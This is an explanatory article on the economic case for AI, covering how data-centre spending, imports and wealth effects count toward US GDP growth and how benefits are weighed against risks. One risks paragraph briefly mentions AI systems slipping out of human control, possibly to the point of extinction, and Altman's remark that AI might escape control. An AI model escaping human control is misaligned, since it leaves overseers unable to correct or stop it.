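# AI's economic benefits and its risks: the evidence on growth and how the two are weighed

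## The argument and the terms it needs

The economic case for artificial intelligence (AI) is the argument that the technology brings investment, higher productivity and eventually great wealth, and that its risks are therefore worth taking. Company executives and politicians tend to make it when someone proposes regulating or slowing AI. It has become more influential as a few American technology companies have begun spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024, and that by 2025–2026 the opportunity was driving many political decisions instead.

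The strongest version of the argument starts from history. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that AI will extend human abilities far more than steam engines or electricity did. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki illustrated the comparison with a rural American town of the 1920s, where people hauled water and washed clothes by hand until the power lines arrived. Electricity also started fires and ruined trades, and its benefits reached households unevenly, as Altman and Pachocki concede, but almost nobody would give it up.

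The rest of the argument depends on compound growth. Output per hour in American business has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*. That amounts to roughly a fivefold rise by 2024. One more percentage point a year, sustained for fifty years, would leave a country about 60 percent richer than it would have been without it. Beside a gain of that size, some fraud, some bad loans and a painful decade for certain occupations look like harms that societies have accepted before and were right to accept.

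This argument combines four claims: that spending on data centres raises GDP now, that people and firms who use AI produce more per hour, that growth will become much faster than it has been, and that all these gains outweigh the harms. People often treat these claims as one, but evidence for one is usually weak evidence for the next. If a country spent 2 percent of its income on tunnels that nobody uses, its GDP would rise while the digging lasted. AI could make most office workers somewhat quicker without changing the growth rate much. Economists disagree on this point. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts the view of the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains", with the view that very large gains for the whole economy are hard to derive from what current models do. Even spectacular growth could be outweighed by the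 harms if it came with a high enough chance of catastrophe.

A defender can fairly reply that the claims support one another. Companies are investing their own money in AI, and they would be unlikely to do so unless they expected customers to find it useful. That is some evidence about future productivity, but it more directly shows what profits investors expect, and a company's profit forecast leaves out harms to other people. Investors have also been badly wrong about infrastructure before, most recently about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s.

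### GDP, growth and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced inside a country in a period. Statisticians usually add it up from the spending side:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports are subtracted because the other items already include purchases of foreign goods, and GDP counts only domestic production. "Real" GDP is adjusted for inflation. The US government reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace.

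A *contribution to growth* is the part of GDP growth, in percentage points, that the national accounts attribute to one kind of spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, gives an example from the end of 2003. GDP grew by 3.6 percent, and consumer spending contributed 2.2 percentage points, so GDP would have grown by 1.4 percent if consumer spending had been flat. The *share* of growth is the contribution divided by total growth, in this case 2.2 divided by 3.6, or 61 percent. Reports on AI often confuse the two. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) cites Oliver Allen, an analyst at the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, who said that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That is 12 percent of growth, so it would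 be wrong to say that AI supplied 0.3 percent of growth or added 12 percentage points.

Shares have a further defect, which the third quarter of 2026 shows well. In the first official estimate GDP grew by 3.4 percent. The breakdown that JEC Republicans (2026), the Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, published has business investment contributing 1.8 points, which sounds like more than half of all growth. But consumer spending contributed 2.5 points, inventories 1.6 and government 0.9. Together these come to 6.8 points, twice the growth that actually occurred, and the accounts balance only because trade subtracted 3.3 points and housing another 0.1. Anyone who quotes a single positive item as a share of the total can make almost any sector look indispensable. (The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) has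 since raised the growth figure to 4.3 percent, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the change partly to the AI build-out.)

A contribution is also an accounting measure, and it does not show what caused the growth. The calculation for 2003 assumes that nothing else would have changed if consumer spending had stood still. In a real economy without data centres, the builders and lenders would have found other work, and interest rates would have been different.

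Productivity can be measured in two ways. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs combined, so TFP growth is the part of output growth not explained by more labour or capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates the difference with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have the same TFP. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is higher, which could be due to better scheduling, better training or anything else not counted in the inputs.

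The agency's handbook chapter, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, puts the relation into a formula, which in words is:

growth in labour productivity ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share of income × growth in workers' skills)

Suppose capital per hour grows by 3 percent and capital earns a third of income. Output per hour then rises by about 1 percent even if TFP does not change. A country that installs and uses many more servers should therefore see some rise in labour productivity because each worker has more equipment, as Bob's diggers did. But someone has to pay for that equipment, whereas TFP growth is more valuable because it yields more output from the same inputs. The larger hopes for AI depend mostly on TFP growth, which is also harder to credit to AI because TFP is a residual that includes better management and economies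 of scale as well as new technology.

### How large the spending is

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and servers. Most AI capex comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from company accounts that four of them (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. The total had been slightly higher in July. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft then cut its figure because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and that its finance chief told analysts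 demand still exceeded supply.

The four companies' budgets for 2026 equal about 2.2 percent of American GDP, which was running at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter. At the companies' third-quarter rate of spending, the share is closer to 2.5 percent. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts hyperscaler capex at 0.3 percent of GDP in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025, and analysts on average expect about 3.1 percent in 2027. Investment peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP in the telecoms boom, in 2000, and at 6.6 percent in the housing boom, in 2005.

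These percentages give a sense of scale, but they do not mean that data centres make up 2.2 percent of American GDP. The companies build all over the world and import much of the equipment. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. But the sum also leaves out every builder except these four. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a higher total for 2026, $777 billion, probably because it covers more firms.

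### Spending is a cost before it is a benefit

Investment counts towards GDP when the building work happens, but any benefit comes later. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, capital differs from other inputs partly because a firm buys it in one period and draws services from it over many, while it wears out and goes out of date. Until those services arrive, society has given up other uses of the same resources. The electricians and power lines could have served a hospital, and Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) makes the same point about land, which could have held a warehouse.

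Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether the centre then stands empty or helps to find a cure for a disease. So a rise in GDP from construction is not yet a gain in living standards, which depend on what people can eventually consume and on how healthy, safe and free they are. The exception is in a slump, when building work employs people who would otherwise have had no job, and their wages are a gain even if the building is never used. This exception does not apply to the United States in 2026. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, notes that the spending arrived in an economy already at what the Federal Reserve, the central bank, considers full employment.

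How soon the benefits must come depends on how long the assets last. Alphabet says that about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. Its capital spending that quarter was $51.4 billion, so the servers and networking equipment accounted for up to $33 billion, and they lose about $5.5 billion of their value each year. Railways and power lines lasted long enough to be useful even if customers took decades to arrive, but most of this equipment will not.

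Furman argues that AI has so far affected the economy mainly through demand, by way of construction and the accompanying rise in share prices. In Furman's simulation, the effect of the build-out is about 0.3 percent of GDP, excluding the rise in share prices and any gain in productivity. Furman believes productivity gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Staff economists at the Federal Reserve hold much the same view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small productivity effects so far, but think large and lasting ones are likely.

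### The risks, and what to compare them with

AI could also cause five kinds of harm. If demand for AI falls short of expectations, the companies investing in it and their lenders lose money, and Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that the boom could require 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, more and more of it raised through forms of debt that hide the risk. Data centres may harm the places that host them, for instance by increasing competition for energy, which the Richmond Fed lists as an effect of so much investment in one sector. Workers may lose their jobs, and Carollo and colleagues already see some effect on people early in their careers. Criminals and hostile governments may use AI to commit fraud, hack systems or make weapons. And people may lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, which some researchers think could end in human extinction.

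It matters which harms the argument covers, because economies recover from stock-market crashes but nobody recovers from extinction. Altman, its best-known advocate, does not apply it to every harm. In October 2026 he said that the benefits of AI far outweigh misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). But he refused to accept catastrophic risks or a loss of control (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*). He has also said that AI might one day escape human control, while warning, according to SiliconANGLE, that this fear could lead people to give up too much liberty for safety.

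Altman was answering Anthropic, which had called for slower development and which builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Neither company wants a world without AI. Their dispute is about pace and precautions, and so are most of the decisions that governments face: whether to speed up permits for data centres, require tests before a company releases a model, pay for safety research, or limit how fast the most powerful systems advance. For decisions like these the total benefit of AI is the wrong number, and so is the total risk. What counts is the difference that the policy makes. A faster policy is better than a slower one if

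benefits (faster) − benefits (slower) > harms (faster) − harms (slower)

Suppose AI will one day add $3 trillion a year to American incomes, and a testing rule would delay this by six months. A ban would cost $3 trillion every year, while the rule would cost about $1.5 trillion once, or more if the benefits keep growing, because each later increase would also arrive six months late. The rule would have to prevent enough harm to justify that cost. Its supporters can count only the part of AI's danger that the tests would remove, which might be small if the work simply moved to another country. Some safety measures may barely slow growth, since companies can keep building data centres while evaluators test a model.

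The same reasoning applies to the $720–740 billion. Only the spending that a particular rule would deter counts against that rule, minus the value of what the same money, workers and electricity would have produced elsewhere.

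## How data-centre spending counts in GDP

Economists have variously attributed 92 percent, about a fifth, and none of American growth in 2025 to AI investment. They used much the same government tables. Most of the difference comes from how they treated imports, and the rest from what they counted as AI and which months they covered.

### A $100 server

All these estimates depend on the last term of the GDP formula, the subtraction of imports. Suppose an American cloud company buys a server for $100, of which $80 goes to factories in Asia and Mexico and $20 goes to the American firms that distribute and install it. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80, and GDP rises by $20, the value of what Americans produced.

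The $80 is subtracted only because it has already been counted as part of the $100. If the server had stayed in Mexico, GDP would have been $20 lower. People often misread the subtraction, and news reports that describe imports as a "drag" that "shaved" points off growth wrongly suggest that GDP would have been $80 higher. An import can reduce domestic production if the buyer would otherwise have bought an American product, but the economist Menzie Chinn points out in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that this hardware has few American substitutes.

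One popular measure of the economy, "real final sales to private domestic purchasers", adds consumer spending and private fixed investment without subtracting imports. Some economists call it core GDP, and it is a useful guide to the trend in demand, as Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) explains. But it counts the imported server at its full $100. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, while GDP grew at 4.3 percent. Anyone who uses the higher figure to show what AI adds to American output is including the work of factories abroad.

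The example leaves out American chip design, which may matter a good deal. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, even though Asian firms make them. If $30 of the $80 is payment for American design, the accounts should also show a $30 export, and GDP should rise by $50. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), of the Bank of Italy, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that the official figures may miss some of this income. Even when statisticians record it, it appears under exports, so an analyst who compares only investment with imports will not see it.

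After its purchase, a server can also add to GDP through the services it provides. When a household pays for ChatGPT, the payment is consumption and adds to GDP directly. When a car manufacturer pays for the same service, it is buying an input, and GDP rises only if the value of the cars rises by more than the cost of its other inputs does. Carpinelli and colleagues think these sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did. They estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. Cloud companies rent out an equivalent rack for $6.6–10.1 million a year, and it costs about $0.2 million a year to run. If the rack is in constant use and rents don't fall, it pays for itself in about a year or less. Their estimate of the effect on GDP is less well supported, because there are no data on how much computing goes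 to final users and they assume that a large share does. GDP also makes no deduction for servers wearing out, and they expect the effect on income after that deduction to be much smaller.

### Which spending to call AI

The national accounts have no line for AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) name this as one of the two main obstacles to measuring AI's contribution, along with the high import content of the equipment. Analysts therefore have to build a substitute measure from existing categories.

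The broadest category in common use is information processing equipment, which includes servers but also photocopiers and medical instruments. Many analysts prefer the narrower "computers and peripheral equipment", which still includes ordinary office computers. Nearly everyone adds software, which greatly increases the total because American companies invest roughly three times as much in software as in computers. Much of that software has nothing to do with AI. Data-centre buildings include the least unrelated spending, but the category is small because most of the money goes into the equipment inside. Annual spending on the buildings was about $41 billion in July 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Some analysts add power stations and grid equipment, which also serve factories and homes, or research and development, which includes drug trials.

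Growth calculations reduce this problem because they measure changes in spending, not its level. If firms buy the same number of office computers every quarter, those computers add nothing to growth, even though they are in the total. But software spending was already rising before the AI boom. Suppose it used to grow by 8 percent a year and now grows by 12. An analyst who credits AI with all 12 points gets three times the figure of one who credits it only with the 4 points above the old trend. Soto and colleagues mention counting only the growth above a pre-2023 baseline, but warn that this becomes less reliable over time as other trends change. Most published estimates credit AI with all of the growth, so they probably overstate its contribution.

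Quarterly US growth is reported as an annual rate, which exaggerates changes further by multiplying them by about four. The rate of 3.4 percent for the third quarter of 2026 means that the economy grew by about 0.8 percent in those three months, as Wolfers (2026) explains in *Unpacking a Datapalooza*. If a shipment of servers arrives in late September instead of early October, its effect on third-quarter growth is magnified in the same way.

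### Estimates for 2025

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Without that investment, he found, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

The calculation counts the imported server at its full price and also divides by a small number. GDP had shrunk at a rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grown at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent, so Furman's 92 percent was about 1.5 percentage points. The government has since revised the figures to growth of 0.1 and 4.0 percent, according to a chart by Brown. If the 1.5 points were unchanged, the share would now be under three-quarters, with no change in what companies spent on AI. Furman also said that the economy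 would probably have grown without this investment, but people who repeat the number often leave that out.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a broader calculation. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) compared the first three quarters of 2025 with the dot-com boom. They used four categories, which Wells lists as information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), a survey of competing estimates, reports that these categories contributed an average of 0.97 points to GDP growth, ranging from 0.48 to 1.30 in individual quarters, compared with 0.81 in 2000. This figure, too, is calculated before subtracting imports. It is good evidence that the investment boom is as large as the dot-com boom, but it doesn't show how much of the equipment was made in the United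 States.

Carpinelli and colleagues covered the same three quarters but subtracted imports. Companies' real investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent, while imports of computers and parts grew at rates of 236, 47 and 24 percent. Subtracting imports cut technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The net contributions in the second and third quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the net contribution averaged around 20 percent of growth, although the three rounded figures average about 0.4 points out of 2.5, which is nearer 15 percent. Both shares are close to the 12 percent that follows from Pantheon Macroeconomics' estimate for the same months.

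The same paper also tests the popular claim that year that AI had overtaken consumer spending as the main source of American growth. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points to growth in the three quarters. The claim had some basis in the first quarter, when consumer spending barely rose, but none by the third.

GDP can also be added up by industry instead of by spending. This avoids the import problem because it counts only each industry's own value added. By this measure, Carpinelli and colleagues find that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together added 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 percent of growth. These figures are higher than the net investment figures, partly because they include services sold to customers and partly because these industries do much work unrelated to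 AI.

Other analysts who adjusted for imports got lower numbers. The survey of estimates lists 0.4–0.5 points from the research firm MRB Partners (0.9 before the adjustment), about 0.2 from the newsletter Apricitas Economics, and about zero from Goldman Sachs. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) gives 0.4 points for the year, but this comes through "various channels", so it may include more than investment.

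The lowest estimate comes from TD Securities, a Canadian investment bank, and covers only the last quarter of 2025. According to FXStreet's *US GDP*, TD calculated that AI investment added 0.7 percentage points to growth, its largest contribution so far, while imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted 1.3 points. The net effect was minus 0.6 points; the government had announced growth of 1.4 percent for that quarter. For 2025 as a whole, TD put the net effect close to zero, because the surge in imports at the end of the year offset three quarters in which AI investment had grown faster than AI imports.

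### The Federal Reserve note

The note by Soto and colleagues is the most useful of these estimates, since it shows its formula and covers several quarters in the same way. They count software, data-centre construction, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. They leave out communications equipment, because it includes mobile phones and broadcasting gear along with the networks inside data centres. For each category the calculation is roughly

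contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × percentage growth in the quarter

A category that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows by 10 percent in a quarter contributes about 0.4 percentage points to annualized GDP growth (0.01 × 4 × 10). The full formula adds a small correction for compounding.

They then apply the same calculation to exports and imports of computers, peripherals and parts. Here they face the difficulty that the trade figures do not separate a server for a data centre from a laptop for a student. As an approximation, they scale each flow by

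w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

If the country imports $60 of capital goods for every $40 of consumer goods, w is 0.6 and they count only 60 percent of the computer imports. This is crude, since servers' share of computer imports surely differs from machinery's share of all imports, but it is better than assuming that households buy no imported computers.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports that AI investment added 1.18 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for net imports. Total growth was 2.1 percent, so AI investment accounted for about a third of it on the net measure. In the last quarter of 2025, the same categories added 0.75 points, or 0.14 after subtracting 0.61 for net imports. The net contribution was therefore about five times as large in early 2026 as in the quarter before, while the gross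 contribution was only about one and a half times as large.

These numbers changed within weeks. An earlier version of the estimate, reported in Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, had AI contributing 0.63 points to first-quarter growth of 1.6 percent. The contribution was later revised up by a tenth of a point, but AI's share of growth fell from 39 to 35 percent because the government had raised its estimate of total growth. *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page where the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) collects its releases, shows how common such revisions are. For the first quarter of 2026, the agency announced growth of 2.0 percent, then 1.6, then 2.1, and in September 2.5. Its figure for the last quarter of 2025 went from 1.4 to 0.7 to 0.5, and now stands at 0.2. When total growth is that small, AI's share of it is misleading. AI's net contribution that quarter had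 fallen to just 0.14 points, but dividing it by 0.2 would make AI responsible for 70 percent of growth.

### The third quarter of 2026

The first release for the third quarter put growth at 3.4 percent. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020, and software investment at 9.6 percent. It also reports a 37.4 percent increase in investment in computers and related equipment, but *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) gives that figure for information processing equipment, a category that also includes photocopiers. The economist James Hamilton called the AI investment "gangbuster" but judged its net contribution more modest because so much of the equipment was imported. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), he attributed the big difference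 from the previous quarter to inventories, the goods that firms hold but have not yet sold.

On November 25 the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised GDP growth to 4.3 percent, which it attributed mainly to investment and consumer spending. Two days later Chinn showed that the revision had also raised AI imports, which weakens its apparent support for the view that AI drives the economy. Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, parts and semiconductors, and found that their contributions to growth roughly cancelled out. Chinn had already called the effect "a wash" in every recent quarter except the second quarter of 2026 in an August post on Econbrowser, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026).

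Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in a Russian business newspaper, cites analysts at the firm Euler who put the import drag from AI equipment at about 1.5 percentage points, and concludes that AI investment is holding American growth back. This repeats the mistake in the $100 server example, because the 1.5 points are only the subtraction for imports, and the same equipment is also added to GDP under investment and inventories.

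The claim that AI supplies half of growth also has a respectable source. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, measures growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, which smooths out the timing of shipments. Technology accounted for 50.2 percent of growth when all information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction were counted and imports were not deducted. The share was 44 percent with only computers and software, and 36 percent after subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors. Knightley considers this last figure the fairest measure but suspects it is slightly too high.

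### From half of growth to nothing

The table gives the main estimates in percentage points of annual growth. It converts ING's shares of growth using growth of about 2.1 percent over the year, the official estimate as of August.

| Estimate | Period | AI investment means | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | first half of 2025 | information processing equipment, software | about 1.5 | not calculated |
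| Rubinton and Patro | first three quarters of 2025 | the same, plus research and data-centre buildings | 0.97 | not calculated |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first three quarters of 2025 | information processing equipment, software | above 1 in the first quarter | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs, in *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* | 2025 | not stated | not stated | about 0 |
| TD Securities, in FXStreet | last quarter of 2025 | AI-related fixed investment | 0.7 | −0.6 |
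| Soto and colleagues | last quarter of 2025 | computers, software, data-centre buildings, power | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | first quarter of 2026 | the same | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Knightley | year to second quarter of 2026 | broad, then narrow | 1.1, then 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | third quarter of 2026 | computers, software | about equal to imports | about 0 |

The estimates before subtracting imports are similar, with most between 0.7 and 1.2 points. Leaving out the photocopiers and medical instruments lowers ING's figure only a little. Nearly all the disagreement is in the last column, where the figures depend on the quarter and on which imports the analyst subtracts. For the last quarter of 2025, TD and the Federal Reserve economists have almost the same figure for investment. Their figures after subtracting imports differ by three-quarters of a point because TD subtracts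 semiconductors as well as computers, and the Federal Reserve economists scale their trade figures down.

Another source of disagreement is how to adjust for prices. Contributions to real growth depend on quantities, and chips have become much more expensive. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that computer prices, which used to fall year after year, rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026. Knightley converts imports into quantities with a producer price index for electronic components, whereas Chinn uses the official inflation-adjusted import figures. Using an index that shows faster price rises gives a lower estimate of the quantity of chips imported, and so a smaller deduction for imports.

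### Does subtracting imports go too far?

Some object that the low estimates subtract too much, because some imported chips are not used for AI and others are still in warehouses. The first point is correct but probably minor. Imported semiconductors also go into cars and household appliances, whose value is counted under consumption or other investment, so it is a mistake to subtract those chips from AI investment. But steady purchases of such chips do not affect growth, and the recent increase in imports is too large for cars and appliances to explain. By TD's count, computers and semiconductors rose from 7.5 percent of American goods imports in 2023 to 16.3 percent at the end of 2025.

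Estimates of AI's contribution to GDP can be wrong in a given quarter if they leave out inventories. Suppose a $100 server, $80 of which is imported value, arrives in September and the buyer installs it in November. In the third quarter imports and inventories each rise by $80, so GDP does not change, but an analyst who looks only at fixed investment and imports records minus $80 for AI. In the fourth quarter investment rises by $100 and inventories fall by $80, so GDP rises by $20, but the analyst records plus $100. The analyst's total for the two quarters is the correct $20, but each quarterly figure is off by $80.

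TD's minus 0.6 cannot be taken literally, because every imported chip also appears elsewhere in the accounts, as investment, inventories, consumption, government purchases or exports. If imports of AI hardware rose by more than AI investment did, some of that hardware must have gone into a category that the calculation left out. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 probably have the same problem. Inventories added 1.6 points to growth in the first release, and Kommersant links the rush of imports to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products that was due to start on December 4. If a third of the inventory increase was AI hardware, AI's net contribution was about half a point rather than zero. When companies install that stock, the error will reverse and AI's contribution will look larger than it is.

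Stockpiling explains less of a low figure over a whole year, since most equipment that arrives in the spring is in use by the winter. Analysts also cannot expect imports to stop once companies have built up stocks. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) argue in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that each generation of this equipment is so much better than the last that companies have to keep buying. The usual deduction for imports may also be too small. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited by Axios, estimates that AI-related products made up 23 percent of all American imports in 2025. About half of that was computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Where spending on data centres and power facilities includes such equipment, an analyst who subtracts only computers still counts foreign production as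 American.

Goldman's and TD's estimates of zero for 2025 therefore deserve some weight, though TD's depends on a spike in the final quarter, and part of that hardware may have entered service in 2026. The Federal Reserve economists' figures for the two quarters on either side of the new year average 0.4 points. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for three quarters also average about 0.4, while MRB estimates 0.4–0.5 for 2025 and ING estimates 0.8 for the year to mid-2026. A direct contribution of 0.4 to 0.8 points a year fits most of this evidence. The true figure could be higher because of American chip designers' unrecorded income, or lower because of the growth in ordinary software.

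## Effects of the spending on the rest of the economy

A direct contribution of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points a year does not mean growth would have been that much lower without AI, because other projects would have used some of the same builders, electricity and savings. As the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli said in PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), "You can’t just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged."

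The direct contribution also leaves out some effects that raise GDP. When builders who would otherwise have been unemployed spend their wages, they create income for other people, an effect economists call the multiplier. Rising share prices encourage shareholders to spend more. The full effect of the build-out could therefore be smaller or larger than the direct contribution.

### Growth without the data centres

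The most careful estimate of the full effect is Furman's simulation, which uses FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers, communications equipment and data centres had risen above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman adds this extra investment to the model and assumes that 75 percent of it is imported, so American producers receive about 0.3 percent of GDP. Their extra income leads to further spending (the multiplier), but the Federal Reserve in the model responds to stronger demand by raising interest rates, which reduces home building and other investment. These two effects roughly cancel out, leaving GDP about 0.3 percent higher and the unemployment rate 0.1 percentage points lower. By this estimate, each extra dollar of investment has added only about a quarter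 of a dollar to American GDP.

The spending took off in mid-2024, so 0.3 percent of GDP amounts to little more than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, well below the direct contributions. Part of the gap arises because Furman leaves out software and counts only spending above the old trend. His estimate would be larger if he assumed a weaker response from the Federal Reserve, and smaller if he assumed that imports made up more than 75 percent of the spending, which he thinks possible. The simulation cannot prove what AI caused, because it applies relationships estimated from earlier decades to a new kind of boom. But unlike most published estimates, it accounts for how the workers and savings would otherwise have been used.

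### Share prices and consumer spending

When Furman adds the rise in AI share prices, the effect doubles to 0.6 percent of GDP, and unemployment is 0.3 percentage points lower. When shares or other assets rise in value, consumers spend more, which is called the wealth effect. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), of the Atlanta Fed, calculate it from household wealth, the share of that wealth held in stocks, and how much more people spend for each extra dollar of stock wealth. Economists disagree most about how much more people spend. Oxford Economics (2025) estimates 14 cents per dollar of financial wealth, so a $1 trillion rise in share prices would add $140 billion to spending, or 0.4 percent of GDP. At 4 cents per dollar, the same rise would add about 0.1 percent of GDP.

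One of the largest estimates comes from the Banque de France. American consumption grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, and Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, attribute about half of that growth to rising wealth. Chinn, on Econbrowser, converts this into about two-thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth. Bigot and Espic used an error correction model, in which consumption follows income and wealth in the long run and gradually returns to that path after departing from it. They fitted the model to American data for 1990–2019 and treated the wealth of the richest fifth of households separately, since richer people spend less of each extra dollar.

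But this figure covers all wealth, and AI is responsible for only part of the rise. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since the launch of ChatGPT. If AI accounts for the same share of the wealth effect, it added roughly a quarter of a point to growth. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) reached a similar estimate. It found that the wealth effect from technology shares was probably close to the contribution from AI investment, which added about 0.3 points to growth in the first half of 2025 after subtracting imports. Goldman Sachs was more cautious, estimating that changes in all household wealth took 0.2 points off consumption growth in the second quarter of 2025 and added 0.3 points in the third, according to investingLive (2025).

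All these figures may overstate the causal effect. Share prices rise when investors expect good times, and consumers who share that optimism would spend more even if they owned no shares. Bigot and Espic control for income, credit and unemployment, but not for optimism. Some of the extra spending also goes on imports, which Chinn's conversion doesn't account for. The economist Dean Baker also thinks richer households are probably spending their stock gains, because total wages rose by only 0.6 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, too little to explain consumption growing at an annual rate of 3.8 percent. He compares a full year of wage growth with a single quarter of consumption growth, but the gap still suggests that something other than wages is supporting consumption.

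Analysts who count both investment and the wealth effect tend to attribute about a third of American growth to AI. PYMNTS reports that figure from Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics and links it to company spending, data-centre construction and the stock market. Knightley (2026) and the analysts in Edwards (2026), *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*, also give a third for 2026. With growth a little above 2 percent, a third is about 0.7 points a year, more than twice what Furman's 0.6 percent of GDP implies. The three estimates agree partly because they all add up the kinds of demand connected with AI. That total equals AI's effect on growth only if AI displaced very little other demand. Pearce makes the more modest claim that the economy would be "running cooler" without the boom.

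### Construction jobs

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment exposed to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank's figure in June was 212,000. The estimate is a comparison with a trend, not a count of people on building sites, and it doesn't show how many people would otherwise have been unemployed. An electrician who leaves an office site for a data centre raises the figure without changing the number of people in work. The work also ends when the building is finished.

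The American labour force is about 170 million people, so Furman's result of 0.1 points lower unemployment means about 170,000 more people in work across all industries. That is about half of Goldman's figure for construction alone. The comparison is rough because the two calculations cover different things, but it suggests that many of the builders came from other jobs.

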